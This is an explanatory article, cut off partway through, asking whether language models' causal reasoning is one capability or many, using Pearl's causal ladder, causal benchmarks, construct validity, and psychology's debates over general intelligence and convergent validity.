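# Is a language model's causal reasoning one capability or many unrelated skills?

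## Causal questions and the tests that ask them

Causal reasoning is working out what causes what, such as whether a drug cures people or is just taken by people who would have recovered anyway. Researchers have written dozens of causal reasoning tests for large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), and readers often take a high score on one test as a sign of a general ability to reason about causes. Are they right, or do the tests measure unrelated skills?

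The answer depends partly on what a causal question is. Several of the best-known tests are based on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels. A small invented hospital can illustrate all three.

### One illness, three questions

An illness is severe in half of the patients who have it and mild in the rest. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severely ill patients recover 50% of the time with the treatment and 40% of the time without it. For mildly ill patients the figures are 90% and 80%. Out of 1,000 patients, then:

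| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Pearl would describe this hospital with a structural causal model, which consists of a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and a rule for each variable that sets its value from its direct causes and chance. In the standard notation, also used in *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026), the model is ⟨V, U, F, P(U)⟩, where V is the variables of interest, U the chance influences on them, F the rules and P(U) the probabilities of U. Here severity has arrows to treatment and recovery, and treatment has an arrow to recovery. The rule for recovery could be that each patient draws a random number between 0 and 1 and recovers if it falls below a cut-off. For severely ill patients, the cut-off is 0.5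 with treatment and 0.4 without it. For mildly ill patients, it is 0.9 with treatment and 0.8 without it.

Association is the lowest level of Pearl's causal ladder. Questions at this level are about what we can infer about one thing by observing another, without intervening. An example is P(recovery | treated), the probability of recovery among patients who got the treatment. The bottom row of the table shows that treated patients recover 58% of the time and untreated patients 72%. A hospital manager who looked only at these rates might well cancel the treatment.

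Intervention, the next level up, is about what happens if we act. It is written P(recovery | do(treated)), where "do" means that we replace the rule by which doctors choose whom to treat with "everyone gets it". Nothing else changes, so half of the patients are still severely ill, and recovery is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. If nobody gets the treatment, recovery is 60%. So the treatment adds ten points, where the records seemed to show a loss of fourteen. Both calculations use the same recovery rates but weight them differently. The association uses the mix of patients among the treated, who are 80% severely ill because doctors give the treatment mostly to people with poor prospects. The intervention uses the mix among all patients, of whom 50% are severely ill. Statisticians call the reversal Simpson's paradox and the reweighting that corrects it backdoor adjustment.

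Counterfactual questions, the top level, are about what would have happened to people whose outcomes are already known. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as usually looking forward and counterfactual ones as looking back. One counterfactual question is whether a patient who got the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it. Of the treated patients, 200 of the 400 severe cases and 90 of the 100 mild ones recovered, for a total of 290. Without treatment, 160 of those 400 (40%) and 80 of those 100 (80%) would have recovered, for a total of 240. If the treatment never harms anyone, all 240 are among the 290 who recovered with it, so the probability that such a patient would have recovered without it is 240/290, or about 0.83.

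Without that "if", the treatment may have cured some severely ill patients while preventing others from recovering. The overlap between those who recover with treatment and those who would recover without it could then be as small as 70 people, and the answer could lie anywhere from 24% to 83%. A perfect experiment on a million patients would not narrow the range, because no patient is ever both treated and untreated. The random-number rule above gives a single answer because anyone who falls below the lower cut-off also falls below the higher one, so under that rule the treatment cannot harm. But the rule is part of the model, and nobody can infer it from the recovery rates.

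The hospital example is typical. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions; *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) gives a short statement of the result. A complete structural causal model does determine the answers at all three levels, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) starts from this fact. Someone who has the right model and can compute with it can therefore answer all the questions above, but someone who has learned only associations, however many, cannot do so without further assumptions.

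### Four families of test

The oldest well-known tests deal with everyday cause and effect. COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, dates from 2011 and has 1,000 questions, each with a one-sentence premise and two candidate causes or effects. In one example from Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, a man has broken his toe, and the solver must choose whether the cause was a hole in his sock or a hammer he dropped on his foot. Random guessing gets about half of the questions right.

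*e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) is larger than COPA, with 21,324 questions in much the same format. Its questions are built from general statements about the world. An annotator saw a statement such as "Copper is a good thermal conductor", wrote a cause and an effect that it would explain, and then added a wrong alternative. In the copper item, Tom holds a copper block and heats it over a fire, and the solver must choose whether his fingers feel burnt at once or the block stays the same. Human raters got 92% of a sample right. In *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) found a less clear item, which asks for the effect of analysing some soil and offers the options "He discovered many different elements" and "He did it".

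Corr2Cause tests the ability to infer causes from stated correlations, without everyday content. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that lists every distinct causal graph on two to six variables, works out which variables are correlated or independent in each graph, and turns these facts into a premise about A, B, C and so on. The solver must judge whether a hypothesis is valid given the premise. For example, one premise describes a closed system of three variables in which A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B, and the solver must judge whether A directly causes C.

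A does cause C. A and B are independent, so they have no direct link, and any connection between them runs through C. If the arrows formed a chain through C in either direction, or if C caused both A and B, then A and B would correlate. The only arrangement left has arrows from A and from B both pointing into C (a "collider"), so A causes C. In the simplest item, there are only two variables and they correlate. The hypothesis that A causes B is then invalid, because B might just as well cause A. A hypothesis counts as valid only if it is true in every graph that would produce the stated pattern of correlations. Fewer than one in five hypotheses are valid in the data set of 207,972 items. Always answering "no" is right on about 85% of the test set, so accuracy is a poor guide. Jin and colleagues prefer the F1 score, which combines the share of "valid" verdicts that are correct with the share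 of valid hypotheses found, and which gives the always-no strategy zero.

In CLadder, the solver calculates the answer from a graph described in the question. Zhijing Jin, the lead author of Corr2Cause, released CLadder with a different team in 2023. The program generates each question by picking a graph, a question type and a set of probabilities, computing the right answer, and writing the problem in English as a yes/no question. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, count ten question types across the three levels of the ladder. A widely used version of CLadder has 10,112 questions.

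Yu and Zhou reprint a CLadder item about whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. The data are roughly as follows. Among patients not assigned to a drug treatment, 71% have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. Among patients assigned to it, the figures are 76% and 8%. The item can be solved with instrumental variables, a method that applies when assignment can affect cholesterol only through the supposed cause, which here is having a sister. The method divides the change in the outcome by the change in the supposed cause: (76 − 71) / (8 − 48) = −0.125. Having a sister lowers the chance by 12.5 points, so the answer is no. A reader could also reach that answer by common sense, without the calculation. Such stories are deliberately absurd. *CRAwDAD* (2025) mentions others in which ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs and the full moon affects vaccination rates.

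CRASS, from 2022, consists of counterfactual stories. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) reports that it has 275 questions, each of which describes an event, changes something about it and offers several possible outcomes. In a question of this type, a woman sees a fire, and the solver must work out that it would have burned her if she had touched it.

### What a solver needs

Put side by side, the five tests have less in common than their shared label suggests.

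| Test | World knowledge | Reading | Arithmetic | Graph rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, e-CARE | Nearly everything depends on it | One sentence and two options | None | None |
| Corr2Cause | None | Long lists of near-identical statements | None | Nearly everything depends on them |
| CLadder | Unnecessary, and misleading in the absurd stories | A paragraph to turn into symbols | Sums, products and ratios of probabilities | Needed to choose the right formula |
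| CRASS | Nearly everything depends on it | Short, but the solver must notice what has changed | None | None |

Answering COPA questions clearly depends on knowledge. *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning* (2021) uses an item in which bananas ripen and people then either squeeze them or eat them. A reader can't deduce the answer from the words alone and has to know that ripe bananas are good to eat. Yang and colleagues, who reviewed 39 causal data sets and tasks, regard such knowledge as necessary for causal reasoning but far from sufficient, since a model may simply retrieve it.

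Corr2Cause is at the opposite end, and a small experiment by its creators shows how hard it is to move its items toward everyday language. They asked the language model GPT-4 to retell some items as everyday stories. It turned the two-variable item into a story about ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance, and explained that hot weather might drive both. That explanation is sensible, but the item rules it out by stating that the system is closed and contains only two variables. The correlation fails to show that one variable causes the other because the causation might run the other way. Once familiar things replace the letters that stand for variables, a solver can use knowledge of the world to reach the correct verdict by an argument that the item rules out.

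Length also adds to the difficulty of Corr2Cause. Its average premise is 424 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and most of it consists of statements that one variable is independent of another given some others. A solver has to keep track of all these statements before applying any causal rule. Yang and colleagues doubt that people would do well on even a handful of variables unless they knew the underlying algorithm. A low score may therefore mean that a model lacks the rules, or that it knows them but loses track of the statements.

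CLadder combines more skills than the other tests. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) divides the task into two steps, extracting the causal concepts from the English and then applying causal inference to them. The second step usually ends in arithmetic, and a wrong answer does not show which step failed. Each CLadder item gives the solver the causal graph to use, so Yang and colleagues seem mistaken in classing CLadder with Corr2Cause as a test of discovering graphs. For the same reason, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, CLadder does not test whether someone can judge that the evidence is too weak for a causal conclusion. Corr2Cause does test a version of that judgement, but only where the facts about independence are complete and certain, which they rarely are in practice.

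An item's position on the ladder also reveals little about what it takes to answer it. CRASS and the top level of CLadder both consist of counterfactual questions, but CRASS requires knowledge of things like fire, while CLadder requires a graph and often a calculation like the one that gave 0.83. Researchers also disagree about which level some CLadder questions belong to. Clarke and colleagues list "effect of treatment on the treated" under intervention, while Yu and Zhou list it under counterfactuals. In the hospital example, this is the difference that treatment made to the 500 people who got it. Of these, 290 recovered and 240 would have recovered anyway, so the effect is ten percentage points. The calculation uses the outcome that treated people would have had without treatment, so Yu and Zhou's label is better, and it agrees with the definition in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*.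 The two studies also classify collider bias (a false link between two causes that appears when one looks only at cases sharing an effect) and "explaining away" (where learning of one cause makes another less likely) differently. Because they disagree on three of the ten question types, a model's score "at the interventional level" doesn't measure quite the same thing in both studies.

### From scores to an ability

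None of this proves that the tests measure different abilities. School exams in algebra and geometry also look different on the page, and yet pupils who do well in one tend to do well in the other. The usual way to put a number on "tend to" is the correlation coefficient. Give two tests, a and b, to the same set of language models, and for each model take the distance of its score from the average on each test. The coefficient is

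r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²],

where i runs over the models and ā and b̄ are the average scores. It lies between −1 and 1. If four models score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on one test and 30, 35, 40 and 45 on another, r is exactly 1, although the other test is much harder. The coefficient is about whether the tests put models in the same order with similar spacing, and it ignores how high the scores are. It is also a fact about a group of models. A single model's scores have no correlation across models, and if every model in the group scores nearly the same, r has little to work with.

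If scores on several causal tests correlate, an unobserved variable may influence all of them. Similarly, if the hospital's notes on severity went missing, the remaining records would still show treatment going together with poor recovery, and a careful analyst might suspect that something unrecorded caused both. Psychologists reason the same way when scores on many tests rise and fall together, and posit an unobserved variable, such as verbal ability, that influences them all. This variable is a hypothesis about why the scores agree. They may also agree because the tests share a format, or because the models that do well saw similar questions in training.

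In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to show that a test measures something unobserved, such as anxiety or intelligence. A thermometer can be checked against a trusted instrument, but no such instrument exists for these attributes, which they called constructs. They proposed that researchers predict how a construct should relate to other constructs and to behaviour, then check whether the test scores relate in that way. If they do not, either the test or the theory is at fault. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. For causal reasoning, one such prediction would be that models good at CLadder are also good at Corr2Cause.

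Articles that introduce language model benchmarks often give no evidence that the benchmarks measure what they claim to. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and an argument that the tasks resembled real work could count as evidence. Of the 445 articles, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar, which is the most important check for a claim about a single ability. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results. The review covered all kinds of language model benchmarks, so its percentages may not hold for causal ones. It also found that 61.2% of the articles defined what they measured as a composite of several abilities,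 while 36.5% treated it as a single whole. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part of a composite separately.

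## What it would mean for causal reasoning to be one capability

People who call causal reasoning one capability of language models could mean any of four things:

- Agreement: models that do well on one causal test do well on the others.
- Shared mechanism: one mechanism inside a model does the causal work in every causal task.
- Transfer: training a model on one causal task improves its performance on the rest.
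- Prediction: success on causal tasks that researchers have tested predicts success on tasks they haven't.

Each claim in this list can be true while the next one is false, though it is easy to assume that the first implies the rest.

Scores on two causal reasoning tests can agree even if a model uses separate mechanisms for each. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both grow with age, and language models' scores on the two tests may rise together because both improve with model size. A larger model tends to remember more facts, which helps with COPA's broken toe question, and to make fewer arithmetic mistakes, which helps with CLadder. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed general benchmarks, not causal ones, and found that the main variable behind the scores appeared to be a proxy for model size.

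Even if two tasks depend on the same mechanism, training a model on one may not improve its performance on the other. Suppose the CLadder and Corr2Cause benchmarks both depend on a component of the model that works out which variables a causal graph implies are independent. If the model's errors on CLadder come from misreading the stories, training on CLadder may improve only its reading of them and leave Corr2Cause scores unchanged.

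Transfer among tested tasks doesn't guarantee success on new ones. Suppose a model trained on problems like the hospital example learns to apply backdoor adjustment, which compares patients within each level of a third variable, to any third variable it is given. This is correct when the third variable is severity, which influences both treatment and recovery, so the model improves on every test with that structure. But the model will get the wrong answer for a drug that works only by lowering blood pressure if the third variable is blood pressure measured after treatment. Treated and untreated patients with the same reading recover equally often, so the model concludes that the drug has no effect.

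### Three explanations for scores that agree

Agreement is the easiest of the four claims to check because it requires only a table of scores, but psychologists have argued for more than a century about what it shows. People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on all the others, a pattern called the positive manifold. In 1904 Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a common cause, general intelligence or g, which he later described as a kind of mental energy.

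In Spearman's model, a test-taker's score on test i is λᵢg + eᵢ, where λᵢ (the "loading") is how strongly the test depends on g, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test. If we scale the scores and g to have a variance of 1, the correlation rᵢⱼ between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ. Among test-takers with the same g, the tests don't correlate. Researchers can check the model without observing g, because it implies that r₁₂ × r₃₄ equals r₁₃ × r₂₄ for any four tests. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, both products are about 0.30. Spearman found that real scores came close to this pattern and took this as evidence for g.

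Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that the same pattern can arise without any common ability. He first made the point with dice in 1916, and Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, goes through the mature version of the argument. Suppose that a mind contains N small skills of equal importance, and that being good at one says nothing about being good at another. Each test draws on a random selection of the skills, and the score is their sum. Test A uses a share p of the skills and test B a share q. The correlation between the tests then follows in four steps:

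1. Let each skill have a variance of 1 across test-takers. Variances of independent quantities add up, so A's scores have a variance of pN and B's a variance of qN.
2. A skill used by A has a chance q of also being used by B, so we expect the tests to share pqN skills.
3. Only shared skills make the two scores rise and fall together. Each adds 1 to the covariance (the average product of the two scores' distances from their means), so the covariance is pqN.
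4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances: pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq).

If each test uses half of the skills, the correlation is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. With 100 skills, each test uses 50, and any two tests share about 25. With ten such tests, the expected number of skills common to all is 100/2¹⁰, or about 0.1. So every pair of tests correlates at about 0.5, although the ten tests probably have no skill in common.

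Thomson's tests also pass Spearman's check, because √p takes the place of the loading λ in the formula. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary showed in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable, though they explain how the brain works in radically different ways.

Tredoux thinks Thomson reintroduced general ability without acknowledging it. Each of Thomson's skills can contribute to any test, so Tredoux sees each one as a small piece of general ability and the pool as g divided into parts. This is a fair objection to Thomson's stronger statements, which attribute the whole pattern to chance. It is a weaker objection to the derivation as a counterexample, because a test-taker who is strong in one skill is no more likely to be strong in another.

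Tredoux's point matters for causal tests because the skills they need are clearly not interchangeable. In a realistic sampling account, tests that share more of the same kinds of skill would correlate more strongly. COPA and CRASS, which both depend on everyday knowledge, should correlate more with each other than either does with Corr2Cause. Human intelligence tests don't always fit this pattern. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate highly. But van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, are unsure how robust those findings are.

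A third explanation comes from ecology. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, imagine biologists who compare several lakes and find that a lake that is good in one respect, such as water quality, tends to be good in the others. The biologists don't have to posit a "lake energy", because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. Perhaps mental skills do the same as a child develops. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of memory. The proposal is called mutualism, and its equation for the growth of skill xᵢ is

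dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where aᵢ is the skill's growth rate, Kᵢ is the level it would reach by itself, Mᵢⱼ is how much skill j helps it, and the sum runs over all the other skills. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each skill ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets.

If two skills help each other equally, with M₁₂ = M₂₁ = c, solving the two equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + cK₂)/(1 − c²), and the same for x₂ with K₁ and K₂ swapped. If the limits K₁ and K₂ are independent and have equal variance, the skills correlate at 2c/(1 + c²). With c = 0.2 the correlation is 0.38, even though the skills have no common cause and separate tests of the two would have no skill in common. Van der Maas and colleagues note in their 2017 article that if all the skills in a larger set help one another equally, the pattern of correlations is exactly what a single g with equal loadings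 would produce.

Gilles Gignac objected that g seems to be stable from the age of three. If mutualism were right, we would expect correlations between abilities to be weak in small children and grow stronger later. Van der Maas and Kan have published a rebuttal. The dispute would be easier to settle for language models, because researchers can save copies of a model during training, its counterpart to childhood, and see whether its skills start to help one another.

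The three explanations have different consequences for transfer. If a common cause produces the correlations, practice on one test helps with the others only if it changes that cause. On Thomson's account, practice helps with any test that uses the practised skills. Under mutualism, practice can help with tests that share no skills with the practised one, but only while the skills are still growing. We can't tell which explanation is right from a table of correlations.

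### Differences between models and the workings of one model

A correlation across a group of test-takers can be misleading about any one of them. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009) give an example in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. Drinking coffee could make every person more neurotic even though people who drink a lot of it are less neurotic than people who drink little. This is Simpson's paradox again, with individuals in place of the hospital's severe and mild cases.

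In 1997, the psychologist Peter Molenaar and two colleagues showed that such comparisons can be misleading. They simulated people whose scores varied over time, and gave each person a different structure. One person's scores might all rise and fall with a single factor (an unobserved variable like g), while another's depended on as many as four. Yet one factor was enough to describe the differences between people. This happened because comparisons between people partly reflect their average scores, and how a person's scores fluctuate around their average doesn't determine that average. In a later simulation, Molenaar estimated people's factor scores both from comparisons between people and from each person's own record. The two sets of estimates correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively.

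Real data also support this. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) found that the day-to-day variation in a person's performance on cognitive tasks has a different structure from the variation between people. Even Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, wrote that g is not a mental process and only reflects some of the differences between individuals.

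The same thing could happen with language models. Suppose ten models handle every causal question with one mechanism, and ten others use a separate trick for each test. If the better models of both kinds are better on every test, a single factor could describe all twenty. Conversely, a causal mechanism that worked equally well in all twenty models would produce no correlations between tests, so someone looking only at the scores would miss it.

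In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that differences in intelligence can cause differences in scores between people, but that the usual statistical models don't support causal claims about a single test-taker, such as the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers. Those models treat a person's intelligence as a constant, and a constant can't covary with anything. Saying that Einstein would have scored lower with an ordinary person's intelligence really just compares him with another person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that any variable that is a cause at all must be a cause within the individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom replied that Weinberger's argument clearly spells out the strong assumptions behind such models.

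With language models this is less of an obstacle, because researchers can change a component inside a model and repeat the same test. It is less clear whether they will find anything as broad as causal reasoning there. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that the mechanisms found so far are mostly narrow, such as those for facts about Paris or for adding numbers. He recommends defining a capability by the kind of relations that Cronbach and Meehl wanted to check, without assuming that it exists as a part of the model. That is reasonable for someone who only claims agreement or prediction, but anyone who claims a shared mechanism is already making that assumption and needs evidence from inside the model.

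### Thermometers and decathlons

Even a very useful causal reasoning score might not reflect an ability. In what psychologists call a reflective measurement model, the thing being measured exists apart from the instruments and causes their readings. For example, when a room heats up, the rise in temperature causes the readings on all the thermometers in it to go up.

A decathlon total works the other way round, because it is made up of the results in the ten events. An athlete who learns to throw the javelin farther gets a higher total but doesn't get better at the high jump. Models of this kind are called formative. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause any of them to do well.

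Removing a test from a reflective score makes the measurement less precise but doesn't change what is being measured, just as temperature stays the same thing when you use one fewer thermometer. Removing a test from a formative score does change what is measured, as dropping the javelin would change a decathlon. For example, an average of COPA, e-CARE and CLadder scores counts everyday knowledge twice, and replacing e-CARE with Corr2Cause would change what the average measures. The two kinds of score also differ when a model improves on one test. With a reflective score, an improvement that comes from the underlying ability should also appear on the other tests, whereas one part of a formative score can improve alone.

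A good statistical fit can't show whether a score measures one capability or just adds up many skills. In Thomson's model, the total of all N of a test-taker's skills correlates at √p with a test that uses a share p of them, and among test-takers with equal totals, the tests are expected not to correlate. Statistically, then, a mere sum of skills does everything that Spearman's g is supposed to do.

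Some statistical methods will produce a summary of any set of scores. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the scores' variation as possible. Borsboom (2006) notes that test scores "cause" a principal component only in the sense that they cause their own total. A researcher who runs this analysis on causal benchmarks will therefore get a main component even if the models have no causal ability for it to reflect. The component may still predict results on other benchmarks well, just as decathlon totals probably predict results in an eleventh event, particularly if it involves running.

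### Do causal tests hang together in people?

If people who are good at one kind of causal reasoning were reliably good at the others, there would be at least one precedent for treating causal reasoning as a single ability. Little research has tested this, especially in adults. In *Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis* (2020), psychologists reported that they knew of no study comparing the same people on finding faults in a system and learning causes from data. They had given both kinds of task to some of their participants. In preliminary results from the learning task, few people made judgements that were correct under the standard theories, and those with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were more likely to do so.

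Researchers have done more work on a test called MicroDYN, in which people experiment with a small simulated system, draw a diagram of what affects what, and then steer the system towards a target. Most of the systems have three inputs and three outputs. Scores correlate with those on other problem-solving tests, and *A longitudinal study of higher-order thinking skills* cites evidence that what these tests have in common helps to explain school grades even after accounting for fluid reasoning. These results seem to point to a single ability, but Schoppek and Fischer (2015), in *Complex problem solving*, describe the test's validity as controversial. One critic, Joachim Funke, argued in *Analysis of minimal complex systems and complex problem solving* (2014) that people can analyse such small systems completely, and that larger ones, which overload working memory, require a different form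 of causal thinking.

The most direct evidence comes from small children. Bauer and Booth (2019), in *Exploring potential cognitive foundations of scientific literacy in preschoolers*, gave 125 three-year-olds three causal tasks. The children had to work out which objects set off a machine, choose the tool that could have changed an object from its "before" picture to its "after" picture, and say what a child with muddy shoes could have done to keep the floor clean. Only scores on the tool task were related to scores on a science test once Bauer and Booth controlled for age, vocabulary and other background factors.

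Margaret Shavlik and colleagues found more unity in a larger study, *Contributions of causal reasoning to early scientific literacy* (2022), which followed 153 children between the ages of three and five. Scores on counterfactual reasoning, causal learning and causal inference fitted a single factor, which was fairly stable as the children grew. The factor did not include tracking which causes go with which effects or resolving confounded evidence, where several possible causes have changed at once. It was also related to scientific literacy, and the children's broader cognitive skills could not explain that relationship.

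Other studies suggest that much of the agreement comes from general ability. In *The Development of Spatial–Temporal, Probability, and Covariation Information* (2021), Dündar-Coecke and colleagues tested 107 children, whose overall causal scores correlated at 0.56 with a test of noticing which things vary together and at 0.54 with vocabulary. Vocabulary therefore predicted causal scores almost as well as a test much closer to causal reasoning did. *To What Extent Is General Intelligence Relevant to Causal Reasoning?* (2022), also by Dündar-Coecke, put the direct effect of general intelligence on children's causal explanations at 66%, and fluid reasoning accounted for a further 28% of the variance.

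*Relations Between Executive Functions and Causal Reasoning in Young Children* concludes that causal reasoning does not develop as a unique capacity. Its main evidence is that different general skills predicted performance on different causal tasks. Among five-year-olds, for example, working memory predicted counterfactual reasoning, while vocabulary and the ability to suppress impulses predicted causal inference. But the study included only 64 five-year-olds, and in a sample that small, a predictor can easily reach statistical significance for one task and just miss it for another.

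In *Developmental Trajectories in Diagnostic Reasoning*, Moeller, Sodian and Sobel (2022) tested how 57 children aged three to six handled confounded evidence. In one task, they put a stick of four bricks, glued together, on a box that lit up, and asked whether the children could know which bricks had lit it. The right answer is no. In another task, bricks X and Y lit the box together, and the children had to choose a second stick to find out whether X worked. The informative choice replaces X and keeps Y. Seeing that evidence is confounded and knowing how to fix it look like two halves of a single skill, and the hospital manager in the earlier example would have needed both before deciding whether to cancel the treatment. Many children managed one task or the other, but the study found no relationship between doing well on one and doing well on the other. The sample was only large enough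 to detect a fairly strong relationship, so a weak one may exist.

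## Do different causal tests agree with each other?

If several tests all measure causal reasoning, language models that do well on one should do well on the others, even when the questions look different. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity. The difference matters because two tests with the same format can agree just because some models handle that format better, such as multiple-choice questions or an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no".

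The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, developed a way to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. Every test combines a trait, which researchers want to measure, with a method, such as a questionnaire or a rating, and both affect the scores. Agreement that comes from the method is method variance. In one of their examples, from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, which would suggest that courteous children were usually honest. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The courtesy and honesty ratings probably agreed because popular children got high marks for everything.

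### Separating content from format

Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure several traits, each with several methods, and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A small one in their article covers people's knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, tested with verbal questions and with pictures:

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictures | Electrical, pictures |
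|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictures | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictures | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a test agrees with a near copy of itself. Campbell and Fiske made four comparisons with the rest:

- Tests with the same content and different formats should correlate well above zero. Here they do, at 0.61 for mechanical facts and 0.51 for electrical ones. This is the evidence of convergent validity.
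- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between tests that share neither content nor format (0.49 and 0.45). They are, though 0.51 only just beats 0.49.
- They should also be higher than the correlations between tests that share only a format (0.63 and 0.64). They are not, so format matters at least as much as content.
- With three or more traits, the same traits should go together in every format. If mechanical knowledge is closer to electrical knowledge than to spelling in the verbal tests, it should be closer in the picture tests too.

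Campbell and Fiske thought that failing the third comparison was typical of research on individual differences. They were also unsure how to interpret the correlations of 0.49 and 0.45 between tests that shared neither content nor format. People with workshop experience might know both kinds of fact. But all four tests were multiple-choice and used the same answer sheets, so the correlations might also arise because some people try harder on such tests than others. Only studies with more varied methods and traits could separate these explanations. The same doubt applies to language models, since even very different causal tests consist of written questions with short answers that a program can mark.

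Psychologists still use the matrix. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh et al., 2026) proposes making the same comparisons with latent correlations, which use several measurements of each trait to correct for random error.

### Levels and formats in CaLM

*Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, the 2024 article that introduced the CaLM benchmark, contains the closest thing to such a matrix for causal reasoning. It scores 28 models, released between 2020 and 2023, on 46 causal tasks. The tasks fall into 21 "scenarios", or types of causal question, such as finding an average treatment effect. The scenarios are grouped into four levels: Pearl's three and, below them, causal discovery, which means identifying what causes what.

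Each task also has one of three modes. Natural tasks use ordinary language. Symbolic tasks are questions about a graph described in letters ("A causes B, B causes D"). Mathematical tasks require a numerical answer. One gives the probabilities of doing well in a course for students who slept enough before the exam and for those who slept too little, and the solver must calculate the effect of sleep to four decimal places.

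If we treat the levels as traits and the modes as methods, CaLM becomes a multitrait-multimethod matrix with gaps. The 46 tasks divide up like this:

| Level | Natural | Symbolic | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Association | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Counterfactuals | 7 | 0 | 10 |

In CaLM, models' average scores on natural and symbolic tasks correlate at 0.81, and their average scores on symbolic and mathematical tasks at 0.72, which suggests convergent validity. The evidence is weaker for symbolic and mathematical tasks when models are compared by rank instead of score. The Spearman correlation is then only 0.39, so a model's rank on one kind of task is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

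A few outstanding models could explain the gap between the ordinary correlation of 0.72 and the rank correlation of 0.39. GPT-4 averaged 71.6% at finding variables for backdoor adjustment, where the runner-up averaged 53.7%, and 14.5% on a mathematical counterfactual scenario, where the runner-up got 8.1%. A model that far ahead on both kinds of task raises the ordinary correlation even if the other 27 models' scores on the two are unrelated, but it affects the rank correlation much less.

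Another problem is that no scenario in the matrix has both symbolic and mathematical tasks, so the two sets of scores differ in content as well as format. Either difference could explain the low rank correlation. Six scenarios do appear in two modes. For example, CaLM has both yes/no questions about average treatment effects and questions that require the exact effect. Correlations between such pairs would be the best evidence of convergent validity in the data set, but CaLM doesn't analyze them separately.

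### Signs of method variance

Tasks in the same mode tend to correlate more strongly than tasks in different modes, as we would expect from method variance. However, CaLM's same-mode figures are slightly inflated because they include each task's perfect correlation with itself. Tasks in the same mode are also often versions of one scenario, such as an easy and a hard set of treatment-effect calculations, so they share content as well as mode.

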